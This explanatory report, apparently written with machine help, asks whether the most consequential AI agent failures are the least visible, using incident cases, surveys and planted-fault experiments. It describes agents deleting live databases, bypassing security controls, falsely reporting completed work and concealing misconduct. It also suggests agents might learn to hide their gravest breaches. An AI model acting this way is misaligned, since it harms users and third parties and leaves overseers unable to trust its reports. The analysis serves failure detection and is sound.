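# Are the most consequential AI agent failures the least visible?

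## What counts as consequential, and visible to whom

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or call services. Its mistakes therefore change files, accounts and other people's affairs. Researchers disagree about which mistakes matter most. Some hold that users catch the shallow failures while the serious ones stay hidden, and others answer that a catastrophe is hard to miss.

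In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, and the founder who was using it complained in public (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). A second, hypothetical agent drafts a market report and gives a competitor's revenue as 4.1 million where the source has 1.4 million. The figure looks plausible, a board bases its budget on it, and nobody opens the source for eight months.

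The second case is invented, but a similar one is documented. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department with the help of a language model. The report contained fabricated references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. People were more closely involved there than in the imagined case, so "agent" fits it only loosely. The deletion looked terrible and the wrong figure looked unremarkable, but that doesn't settle which did more harm.

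### Harm done and harm averted

Realised severity is the harm a failure did before somebody stopped or repaired it, including its size, its reversibility and the number of people affected. Potential severity is the harm the same failure would have done if nobody had intervened. The two can differ greatly. If a user sees an agent about to erase a customer table and kills the process, realised severity is close to zero, while potential severity is the harm that losing the table would have caused. Recovery matters as much as interruption. In the Replit case, the founder seemed to believe the agent when it said the deletion was final, but the news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

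The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, draws a similar line in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper calls an event an AI incident if it leads to actual harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards. It also defines two more severe categories. Serious incidents include those that cause a death or irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, while disasters disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These categories sort events, but comparing failures requires grading each one on both the harm it did and the harm it nearly did, because a failure that does minor harm can come close to doing enormous harm.

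Potential severity is much harder to grade because it concerns something that did not happen. The assessor has to decide who else would have noticed the failure, and when. For example, a colleague might have stopped the deletion at the second table.

A companion page, OECD's *Name it to tame it*, adds the potential to recur to the dimensions of harm. This matters a lot for agents because the same software runs many times. Suppose a billing agent overcharges 5,000 customers a month by $25 each. Few of them check, and none suffers much. After a year the total is $1.5 million, well above the $400,000 that another company might spend on rebuilding a deleted database. Perset and Aranda's definitions cover a "series of events", so smaller incidents can together count as a serious one.

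But adding up harms has limits. A loss that 60,000 people can easily absorb between them could ruin a single firm, and it makes no sense to weigh a death against many small refunds. "Consequential" can therefore mean either the worst single failure or the kind of failure that does the most total harm. Switching between these meanings can make hidden failures seem worse than the argument supports.

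Small harms add up over time, and how long they continue depends on who notices. The silence period is the time between the start of a failure and the moment a person recognises it. If somebody spots the overcharging after one month, it has cost customers $125,000; after twelve, it has cost them the full $1.5 million. This complicates comparisons between visible and hidden failures. If two errors have the same potential severity but somebody stops the obvious one early, the hidden one ends up with the greater realised severity only because nobody stopped it. If nobody ever notices an error, its realised severity equals its potential severity.

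Pandey and Singh (2026) leave severity out of *Failure Atlas*, their small catalogue of faults in the gateways that pass requests to language models, because, they say, detectability almost entirely determines it. That is partly right for realised severity, but for potential severity it assumes an answer to the question of whether the worst failures are the hardest to see. One fault they class as easy to detect ends with a gateway rejecting every new request on a customer's key, which is bad by most standards, while a wrong digit in a draft that nobody uses is both undetected and trivial.

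### Four observers

Whether a failure is visible depends on who is observing it. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe this in Microsoft's cloud systems. In one of their examples, a system's request-handling module is stuck, but its heartbeat module still sends regular signals that the system is running. The error handler relies on these heartbeats, so it treats the system as healthy while the client's request goes unanswered. Huang and colleagues call this differential observability, meaning that one party suffers from a failure that the party responsible for detecting it does not notice. The reverse also occurs, but it is benign because the monitor finds the fault before it affects any customer.

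A failure's visibility can change over time. A memory leak begins as a latent fault that affects no one. Later it slows the service for customers while the monitor still shows the system as healthy. Eventually it crashes the machine, and everyone notices.

That model needed only two observers, but an analysis of who can see an agent's failures needs at least four: the agent's user, the operator's monitoring, an auditor, and any third party the agent injures.

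The user reads the agent's messages and sometimes inspects its work. Other people can learn from the user mostly through pushback, meaning a correction, objection or complaint in the conversation. An invisible failure is one to which the user shows no overt reaction, whether or not they noticed it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses the same test, that the user "gave no overt indication that there was a problem". One of the paper's types is the walkaway, an abrupt and unexplained end to a conversation. A failure can therefore count as invisible even when the user saw that the answer was wrong and closed the window.

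The operator is whoever runs the agent, and much of an operator's monitoring consists of automated checks on error codes, response times and the like. A loud failure announces itself through an explicit error or obvious damage. A silent failure raises no usable alarm while automated checks report that all is well. Authors draw this line in different places:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, asks whether a faulty tool returned an explicit error to the agent or a well-formed but wrong value. Severity plays no part in the distinction.
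- *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses "silent" for an unfinished task with no exception, no error code and no unusual delay.
- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reserves the word for an unsuccessful run whose last step was correct.

Suppose an agent gives up halfway through a task, on a step that is clearly wrong, without producing an error message. This is a silent failure under the definition in *Structural Baselines* but not under the one in *Locating Hidden Failures*, so rates of "silent failure" from different papers may not measure the same thing.

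A failure can be invisible to the user without being silent. For example, a nightly job can crash with a full error message while its user is asleep, and the user may never comment on it. A silent failure can also be visible, as when a user complains about a wrong answer while every dashboard shows green.

An auditor is anyone, whatever their title, who reviews finished work and is able to check it, such as the academic who looked into Deloitte's references. Auditors can find errors that no one complained about and no alarm detected, but only in the work they choose to examine, and they often find them late.

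Harm is externalised when it falls on someone other than the agent's user or operator, and that person may be the only one who feels it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while exploring a booking system, removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore their place. The user lost nothing. The other member had no conversation with the agent in which to object, and may not have known that an agent was involved. Pushback is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

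Wu (2026), who operates a personal assistant built on language models, argues in *When Errors Become Narratives* that every incident report should record how long the failure went unnoticed (the silence period) and who noticed it (the discovery channel). The discovery channel may be an alarm, a user, an audit or an injured third party.

### Three ways of staying hidden

Sometimes a failure produces no signal. A wrong revenue figure can have the right format and a believable size, giving readers no reason to check it. An audit could still create a signal by comparing the figure with its source.

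In other cases a signal exists but nobody recognises it. One component of Wu's system could not find a file it needed and fell back to a cruder mode for five days. It recorded this in its log, but nobody read the entry. Wu's broader category is error signals that never reach a human in actionable form. This includes alerts with the cause removed, which tell the recipient that something broke but not what.

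Finally, people may recognise a failure and not report it. For example, an engineer might restore the data, apologise to the customer and take no further action. The silence period is over by then because a person knows about the failure, but the public still does not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. Choices like these affect whether anyone else outside the company hears of such a case.

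These states are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A company can't report a wrong digit that no one has spotted, even if the law requires it to report failures, and a better alarm doesn't help when the company has already recognised a failure and kept it to itself.

An agent's deployment record consists of the usage logs, complaints and incident reports that accumulate while it is in use. Detection probability is the chance that a failure of a given kind is recorded there as a failure within a stated time. For any one discovery channel, it is the product of three probabilities: that the failure produces a signal, that a person recognises that signal, and that the person then reports it, even if only by complaining in the chat. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 over six months, the detection probability is 0.1, so nine in ten such failures leave no identifiable trace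 through that channel.

### Three claims and their tests

Arguments about hidden agent failures tend to conflate three claims: that most failures are invisible, that severe failures are less visible than mild ones, and that records of failures understate the severe ones. None of these claims implies either of the others, as the invented counts below show for two agents that have each failed 1,000 times. In these counts, a failure is "visible" if the user pushed back.

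| | Failures | Visible | Invisible | Share invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, mild | 900 | 120 | 780 | 87% |
| Agent A, severe | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Agent A, all | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Agent B, mild | 900 | 190 | 710 | 79% |
| Agent B, severe | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Agent B, all | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 80% |

For both agents, 80% of failures are invisible. But agent A's severe failures are far more visible than its mild ones, while agent B's severe failures are less visible than its mild ones. The overall rate doesn't show this difference. A collection of frightening examples doesn't either, because even agent A has twenty severe failures to which no user reacted.

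Researchers can test whether most failures are invisible without measuring severity. They need someone other than the user to check a sample of sessions for errors, and a count of how often the user reacted to those errors.

The claim that severe failures are less visible is harder to test, and it is the only one of the three that answers this report's question. Testing it requires measuring severity and visibility on the same failures, and finding those failures in a way that does not depend on anyone having noticed them. Researchers also have to say which observer they mean, because a failure hidden from the user may be plain to the operator. They should grade potential as well as realised severity because, as with the two equal errors, one failure may do less harm than another only because somebody stopped it. Ideally, the graders do not know whether the user complained, since a complaint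 can make a failure look graver than it was. Splitting failures into mild and severe can also hide differences among the severe ones, and "most consequential" refers to the worst of these. If one of agent A's twenty invisible severe failures did more harm than the other 99 severe failures combined, the reassuring 20% would be badly misleading.

Testing the claim about records requires comparing them with an independent count of failures by severity. Wang and colleagues worked from public incident repositories and had no such count, so they present their figures as describing reported cases, not how often agents fail.

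"Understate" also needs a definition, because a record can understate the number of severe failures while overstating their share. Suppose agent A has 1,000 failures, 100 of them severe, and its record consists only of user complaints. If 80 of the 200 complaints concern severe failures, the record misses 20 severe failures but puts their share at 40% instead of 10%, because the detection probability is 0.8 for severe failures and about 0.13 for mild ones. Suppose the operator then publishes all the complaints except 75 severe cases that it settles privately. The published record contains 5 severe failures among 125 entries, or 4%, and understates both their number and their share, even though users complained about 80 of the 100 severe failures at the time.

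## Why severe failures might go unnoticed, and why they might not

Severe failures are not by definition hard to see, so the claim that the worst agent failures are the least visible needs a reason why severity and invisibility would go together. Several writers think they have one. Pandey and Singh reported in July 2026, as their principal finding, that the most operationally severe failures in gateway software are silent. Wu starts from a similar premise, that the most damaging failures in production systems are not crashes, and takes it from older research on cloud services and on faulty hardware that runs slowly for hours before anyone suspects the disk. Potts and Sudhof call invisible failures "the most dangerous category", but the phrase comes from their instructions to a model for labelling conversations, so it is an assumption of their study and not a result.

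Pandey and Singh's own evidence is thin. Their catalogue has five entries, of which two are silent. In one, two requests in the same session both read the conversation history, and whichever finished last overwrote the other's turn. In the other, a gateway gave several tool calls the same index number, so the receiving program joined their contents together. The error surfaced a turn later and looked like a network problem. Both faults are serious, but one of the loud entries is a "retry storm", in which 100 agents all retried at the same instant after a brief outage, kept hitting the provider's rate limit and brought down the gateway. Losing a turn of conversation does not seem worse than that. The case that severe failures go unnoticed therefore rests less on this catalogue than on the mechanisms that could hide them, of which there are at least five.

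### How the worst failures could stay hidden

**Users notice failures they can easily check.** In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) listed 23 types of agent failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users about them, with 14 to 17 people rating each type. Thirteen of 16 raters had encountered an agent that flattered them, and 15 of 17 had encountered one that gave in to them despite contrary evidence. Users can see both failures in the agent's replies. Only 5 of 17 had encountered an agent that bypassed a security control. Mittal and colleagues suggest that this may happen outside the user's view.

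Code that passes its tests can still have flaws that a glance won't reveal. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks on code-security tasks and, among 1,030 valid runs, confirmed 170 patches that passed the functional checks but kept or introduced a vulnerability. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rate is weak evidence about newer agents, but tests like these would miss the vulnerability whichever model wrote the patch.

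Still, the subtle failures this mechanism hides are not always severe. A wrong digit is as easy to miss in a page number as in a drug dose. The mechanism supports the thesis only where severe mistakes tend to take more expertise or effort to check than minor ones, which is plausible for security holes but much less so for deleted files.

**Catching a failure early stops it from becoming severe.** One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study found that an agent had changed more code than the task called for, so they compared the versions, discarded the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand. They rated the failure "slightly serious". Another stopped an agent that was over-engineering a design, left its work unmerged and rated the failure "not at all serious". Either might have rated the failure differently if the code had gone into a product. When users catch many failures at this stage,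 the failures they know about will look mild partly because they caught them in time.

**Harm accumulates while a failure goes unnoticed.** An agent from Lovable, a company whose tool builds websites from written requests, produced a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Testing the first application with a stranger's account would have revealed the flaw before it reached the others.

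**Harm falls on people who send the operator no feedback.** Wang and colleagues also describe an agent at a financial services firm that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded like routine administration. The firm had no approval step before the export, and the system logged the operation only after the data had left. The requester got what they asked for, while the customers, like the member who lost a place on the waitlist, were outside the conversation. Children are in a similar position. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, found that every account came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator.

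**An agent may misreport or conceal serious misconduct.** A Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection found that an agent had falsely reported updating one of 15 files. Their classifier labeled 679 of 6,623 reported failures, about 10%, as false accounts of this kind. Researchers have also found misreporting in recorded coding sessions, and accounts of the 2026 breach by OpenAI's own agents describe concealment.

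A false completion report can hide a trivial omission as easily as a disaster, so ordinary misreporting doesn't make severe failures less visible than mild ones. Severe failures would be less visible if agents concealed serious misconduct more often than small lapses. This could happen if training penalised the gravest breaches most heavily and agents learned to avoid the penalty by hiding them. But the gravest breaches may still be no harder to detect, because they tend to involve more steps and leave more evidence.

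### Why a disaster might be hard to miss

Sceptics can reply that large damage leaves traces. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. A company would notice such a loss even without a monitoring dashboard. Harm to outsiders can also be noticeable. In another case, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours, and the people who lost the service could tell that something was wrong even though they had never dealt with the agent.

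People who lose a lot have more reason to complain, sue or call a journalist, and investigators spend most of their effort on disasters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes entry into a public incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, a record of it has to reach somebody who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's scope. Acute, dramatic harms to vocal, well-resourced people are the most likely to get through. One of the framework's examples is a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle that a regulator then investigates.

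Medicine has studied this problem for much longer, because drug regulators also depend on people noticing and reporting bad reactions. Some evidence suggests that severe reactions are more likely to be reported. Research cited in *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* found that Swedish hospital doctors considered severity the most important factor in deciding whether to report a reaction. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided*, a study of German reports, found that physicians described serious reactions more completely than minor ones and suggests that they may also report them more often.

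Severe drug reactions can be more likely to be reported than mild ones and still be mostly missing from the official record. In a five-year study of five Swedish hospitals, doctors reported only 14% of serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, by contrast, cases were reported for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

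The comparison with agents is imperfect. Toxic epidermal necrolysis has obvious symptoms, and the missing Canadian cases had been recorded somewhere, so doctors probably recognized the cases but didn't report them. An agent's worst failure could go either unrecognized or unreported. Companies may also have less reason than doctors to report failures. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the industry has little incentive or obligation to publish the problems it finds during development and testing.

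### A threshold for noticing

A simple model shows how far the sceptics' reply can go. Suppose a fault does harm at a steady rate of h dollars a day, and that somebody notices once the accumulated harm reaches a threshold T. The silence period is then T/h days. If the operator needs another d days to stop the agent, the total harm is

H = T + hd

Let T be $10,000 and d be one day.

| Harm per day (h) | Silence period (T/h) | Total harm (H) |
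|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 days | $10,100 |
| $1,000 | 10 days | $11,000 |
| $5,000 | 2 days | $15,000 |

The third fault is fifty times as fast as the first but does only about 50% more harm, because people notice it much sooner. As long as the operator reacts quickly, total harm stays near the threshold. In this model, the slowest faults go unnoticed the longest, which counts against treating a long silence as a sign of a grave failure.

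This limit depends on several assumptions, and real agents can break each of them.

One assumption is that harm arrives gradually. If it comes in a single step, the total can overshoot the threshold by nearly the size of that step. A $400,000 database that disappears in nine seconds is a loss of forty times the threshold before anyone can react. This doesn't support the claim that severe failures are less visible, because the victim notices almost immediately, although that may be too late to matter. Cases where the damage is both sudden and quiet do count against the sceptics' view. Copying 45,000 customer records is an example, because the originals stay where they were and everything continues to work.

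The model also treats the harm as falling on one observer who keeps a running total. The billing agent overcharges 5,000 customers by $25 a month. If each customer investigates only after losing $400, nobody complains for 16 months, by which time the overcharges total $2 million. The total can grow this large because each customer has a separate threshold and compares only their own loss with it.

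But when harm is spread over more people, more people can notice it. If each of the 5,000 customers has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of checking the first bill, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%. Thinly spread harm therefore stays hidden mainly when nobody investigates the complaints. For example, the support desk might refund $25 to five annoyed customers and never ask whether their complaints have a common cause.

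Harm can also go unnoticed because it builds up slowly. Many alarms respond to the rate of harm, not the total. A fault that costs $100 a day will never set off an alarm with a threshold of $500 a day, although it costs $36,500 a year. Incident databases can miss gradual harm too. The two that supplied the cases for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that it must be "sudden", so harms that build up without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives growing dependency and subtle persuasion as examples, and says they are probably under-counted. This is a reasonable inference from how the databases work, but nobody has counted the missing cases.

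The last assumption is that people trace the harm to the agent. Suppose they correctly attribute only a fraction a of it, and act once the attributed part reaches the threshold T. The total harm by then is T/a. If a is 2% and the threshold is $10,000, they act only after $500,000 of harm. If a is zero, they never act, and the harm has no limit.

The best-known example of such a failure is the British Post Office's Horizon system, which *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) discusses as an AI disaster. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not an AI agent, but AI agents could fail in the same way. From 1999 onward, it produced false discrepancies in branch accounts. The people relying on it treated its figures as true, and more than 700 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted as a result. The harm was obvious to those who suffered it, but its link to the software had not been established.

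Agents can produce this kind of confusion on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues describe a trial in which Amazon used independent retailers' public websites to create listings for their products without their knowledge, in some cases with the wrong price or stock. The listings looked like any others, so a shopper who saw a wrong price would have had good reason to blame the retailer.

### When silence makes the severity

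Another objection is to the thesis itself. A failure ends up doing more harm when it goes unnoticed, so the way people measure harm may build in a link between severity and invisibility.

Suppose 100 identical faults each do $1,000 of harm a day, with no threshold to limit the harm. By chance, somebody notices half of them after 2 days and the other half after 200. Each fault in the first group does $2,000 of harm, and each in the second does $200,000. A researcher would find a perfect correlation between how much harm a fault did and how long it went unnoticed, but would learn nothing about which kinds of fault tend to stay hidden, because these faults were all of the same kind.

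Pandey and Singh treat severity as almost entirely a matter of detectability. They therefore assume that the most severe failures are silent, and didn't need a catalogue to reach that conclusion.

Mittal and colleagues' survey appears to provide the most direct evidence for the thesis, but it has a related problem. Participants read short scenarios and rated, on five-point scales, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 types of failure, the rank correlation between the two ratings was −0.61, meaning that people generally judged the more serious types harder to notice. They rated bypassing security controls (4.24) and exposing information (4.14) as the most serious, and an agent misstating which tools it had (1.83) as the least.

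These are perceptions, and one may have caused the other. A participant who thinks they would never have spotted a failure may well rate it as more serious for that reason. Mittal and colleagues write that people "assumed" the less noticeable failures to be more severe. Nobody measured how much harm such failures do or how often users miss them.

People who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Imagined failures may be scarier than real ones, but people can also only report failures they noticed. Someone whose agent leaked a file without their knowledge would say it had never happened to them. Only 1 of 14 raters said that an agent had exposed their information, and the survey can't show whether such failures are rare or whether victims rarely discover them.

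A fair test has to grade potential severity, or harm per day, without considering how long a fault went unnoticed. All 100 faults in the example above would then receive the same grade, and the correlation would disappear.

Not all five mechanisms would pass such a test. Early catches and accumulating harm describe how noticing a failure affects its severity, so they explain a link between visibility and realised severity but predict none with potential severity. Work that is hard to check, victims who can't complain and deliberate concealment could all make a serious fault harder to detect in the first place, so a non-circular version of the thesis has to depend on these three.

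The circular version still has some use. If a fault does harm at a steady rate, detecting it in half the time halves the harm, regardless of why it went unnoticed. But an operator can't use the circular version to decide which kinds of failure to look for.

### What a record admits

Even when severity is graded fairly, a record of failures can mislead because it leaves cases out. Suppose an agent has 1,000 failures, 100 of them severe, and users notice and report 20% of them early, regardless of severity. Their reports contain 20 severe failures and 180 mild ones. The reports miss 800 failures, but 10% of the reported failures are severe, the same share as among all 1,000.

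If users instead notice only 2% of the severe failures and still notice 20% of the mild ones, the reports contain 2 severe failures out of 182. That is 1.1%, about a ninth of the real share of 10%.

A much safer agent could also produce the same record. If an agent had 900 mild failures and only 10 severe ones, and users noticed 20% of each, their reports would contain 180 mild failures and 2 severe ones. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which of the two agents produced them. Correcting the record requires an outside estimate of how many failures users miss.

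Incident databases introduce another distortion by over-representing severe failures. A mild failure usually gets in only if somebody notices it at the time and complains. A severe one can get in later, once the damage has attracted reporters or lawyers. Suppose, as a simplification, that a database includes every failure that is either noticed early or severe. If users notice 20% of all failures, it holds 280 cases: the 180 mild failures that users noticed and all 100 severe ones.

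| | Severe | Mild | Severe share | Severe, noticed early | Mild, noticed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100 | 900 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| User reports | 20 | 180 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| User reports if users notice 2% of severe failures | 2 | 180 | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Database | 100 | 180 | 36% | 20% | 100% |
| Database if users notice 60% of severe failures | 100 | 180 | 36% | 60% | 100% |

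Users noticed severe and mild failures at the same rate, but within the database they noticed 20% of the severe failures early and 100% of the mild ones. The admission rule created the whole difference by leaving out the 720 mild failures that nobody spotted. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

In the table's last row, users notice severe failures three times as often as mild ones, so the thesis is false there, yet the database still appears to confirm it. Relaxing the rule doesn't remove the bias. If only half of the 80 severe failures that users missed reach the database, it contains 60 severe cases, and users noticed 20 of them (33%) early. The mild cases stay at 100% as long as they enter the database only by being noticed.

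Bajaj's collection of 36 public incidents is weak evidence on whether severe failures tend to be silent. The incidents came from sources that included court documents, regulatory filings and company post-mortems. Nineteen of them (53%) were silent, and 81% were of critical or high severity. Bajaj acknowledges that incidents which reach courts and regulators are severe by definition, and only about seven of the 36 fall below "high", which is too few for a useful comparison. Bajaj also counts failures as silent if they came to light through a user's complaint, so users noticed some of the failures that monitoring missed.

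News coverage also affects which failures are recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database depends on media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events, and that such databases typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. Mild failures that are neither surprising nor controversial have almost no chance of being included, and severe ones may not have much more.

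Experiments can also restrict which failures they include. Bai and colleagues considered a patch only if it had passed the ordinary checks and an automated screen had then flagged a high-severity weakness or a high risk of exploitation. All 170 of their failures are therefore both silent and potentially serious. The collection is good evidence that such failures exist, but it contains no minor silent failures, or serious failures that the ordinary checks caught, to compare them with.

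## Experiments with planted faults

A deployment record can't show how many failures are missing from it, because nobody knows the total. Researchers who plant faults in an agent's tools know how many there are. For example, if they break a tool in 400 trials and the agent reports the fault in 240, they can count the 160 misses without waiting for anyone to complain. They can also plant different kinds of faults and compare how often each kind goes unnoticed.

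Because researchers choose which faults to plant, the results don't show how often such faults occur in real use. Researchers can also plant only errors for which they know the right answer. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos with wrong ones and asked 12 experts to check them. They left 8 of the 34 planted errors out of the analysis because experts disagreed about the right score or would have needed knowledge from outside the video. This made the remaining errors fair tests, but errors that take outside knowledge to spot are also the most likely to stay hidden in practice, so experiments like this may overstate how well people catch errors.

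### Faults in an agent's tools

Kraishan builds on four earlier projects that planted faults in the tools that language models use. Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a broken calculator and found that they often accepted its wrong answers when no error message appeared. A short disclaimer in the prompt helped. ReliabilityBench tests agents with timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses. PALADIN trained agents on planted errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. ToolMaze varies whether faults are explicit or implicit and whether they are temporary or permanent, and recovery fell most when the faults were implicit.

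An agent can fail a task because it didn't notice a problem, or because it noticed but couldn't recover. To measure noticing and recovering separately, Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In four of the five conditions, one tool call was meant to go wrong. The tool timed out, disappeared from the list of available tools, rejected a parameter whose name had changed, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing. Only the wrong value came without an explicit error. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

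A language model then read the tool's result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both judged.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended in the usual state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
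| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Across the three explicit errors, agents treated the error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% for wrong values. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at about the same point in the tasks, so timing doesn't explain the gap between those two.

Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had worked (first row of the table), so some of the apparent detections of faults may have been objections to something else. If agents would have raised such objections just as often in the wrong-value trials, then the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials in which they would not have objected anyway: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). The same correction gives about 88% for explicit errors.

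Users often can't learn of a tool fault unless the agent notices it. In 39% of the wrong-value trials, the agent used or reported the value as if it were correct, compared with 4% for explicit errors.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faults as problems and 10.4 points more likely to change their next step. Reasoning and ordinary models recovered about equally often. The first difference was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points, while for DeepSeek it was small enough to be chance. Three pairs are too few to establish anything about reasoning models in general, and none of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026.

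Kraishan also tried telling the agent to check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. In 480 trials with one pair of models, this made no clear difference. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues had more success with their disclaimer, but their models only had to accept or reject a single output. Kraishan's agents had to notice the anomaly during a longer task, and Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective there.

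### "Visibility, not severity"

In the heading for the main result, Kraishan claims that detection depends on "visibility, not severity". The data support the claim about visibility. The evidence that severity doesn't matter comes from the three explicit errors, which agents noticed at almost identical rates even though the missing tool reduced their chances of finishing as usual far more than the other two did.

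That is some evidence, but explicit errors are a poor test of whether severity matters. An agent that receives an error message knows something is wrong, however much is at stake. Severity would be more likely to matter for quiet faults, where the agent has to decide whether a result deserves a second look. Kraishan planted only one kind of quiet fault and did not vary its severity by making some wrong values seriously harmful and others harmless.

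The experiment also measured little of the harm that a wrong value could do. Kraishan's software changed only what the tool returned to the agent, so the agent might read the wrong account balance while the account still held the right amount. Kraishan scored recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated system with its state after a run without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, a difference well within the normal variation between runs. But a user who acted on the wrong balance could lose money even if the system ended in the right state, and the run would still count as a success.

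The worst fault was therefore a loud one, by the only measure of damage that Kraishan used. The study shows that agents miss quiet faults more often than loud ones, but it gives no reason to think that quiet faults do more damage.

Noticing a fault didn't clearly help agents recover either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they treated the result as a problem and in 55.7% of trials where they did not. This comparison mixes different faults. When Kraishan compared trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, but the link weakened and could have been due to chance once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running.

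### Insecure code that passes its tests

Bai and colleagues did measure severity. They gave the agents code or tasks with known security weaknesses, rather than tampering with the agents' tools, so they knew what to look for in the results. Of their 150 tasks, 85 came from a set of insecure snippets that the agent had to rewrite securely, and 65 came from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

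An automated security screen flagged 252 of the patches that passed the functional checks in the 1,030 runs. One researcher read every flagged patch and rejected 82 as false alarms. The vulnerability was plainly there in 131 of the remaining 170, and in the other 39 the agent had attempted a defence but left a plausible way around it. A second researcher independently judged 35 cases and agreed with the first on 28. The screen scores exploitability by matching patterns in the code, such as outside input near a dangerous command, not by attacking the patched programs.

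The same review rated how serious each flaw was:

| What the agent did | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Mean exploitability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a needed defence | 17 | 31 | 34 | 0 | 10.7 |
| Added a weak defence | 5 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 17.7 |
| Introduced a new flaw | 0 | 5 | 46 | 1 | 8.0 |
| All | 22 | 53 | 94 | 1 | 11.4 |

Of the 170 silent failures, 75 (44%) were of high or critical severity. Most of the critical ones let an attacker run arbitrary code, or loaded untrusted data in a way that could allow it. This is good evidence that severe failures can be silent, but it isn't an estimate of how often agents leave vulnerabilities in real repositories, partly because Bai and colleagues chose many of the later tasks to fill gaps in their list of failure types.

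Bai and colleagues point out that functional tests missed the critical flaws as well as the lesser ones. But the collection excludes every patch that failed those tests, and nobody rated the flaws in those patches, so it can't show whether the tests are more likely to miss critical flaws than minor ones.

Their finding about AI reviewers has the same weakness. Of the 170 failures, 115 came from frameworks in which several agents work together, often including one that reviews the code. The reviewer rarely flagged the vulnerability. But if a reviewer had caught a flaw and another agent had fixed it, the resulting secure patch would not have been among the 170. The collection is therefore evidence that reviewers sometimes let critical flaws through, but not of how often they stop them.

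The weak defences are more relevant to whether hidden failures are worse. A patch that visibly checks its input may reassure the person reading it, and these patches had the highest average exploitability score. If readers miss such flaws more often, then the flaws that are harder to see are also easier to exploit, but nobody tested whether readers do miss them more often. The severity ratings offer much less support, since 61% of the weak defences were rated high or critical, compared with 59% of the missing ones.

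### People checking an agent's work

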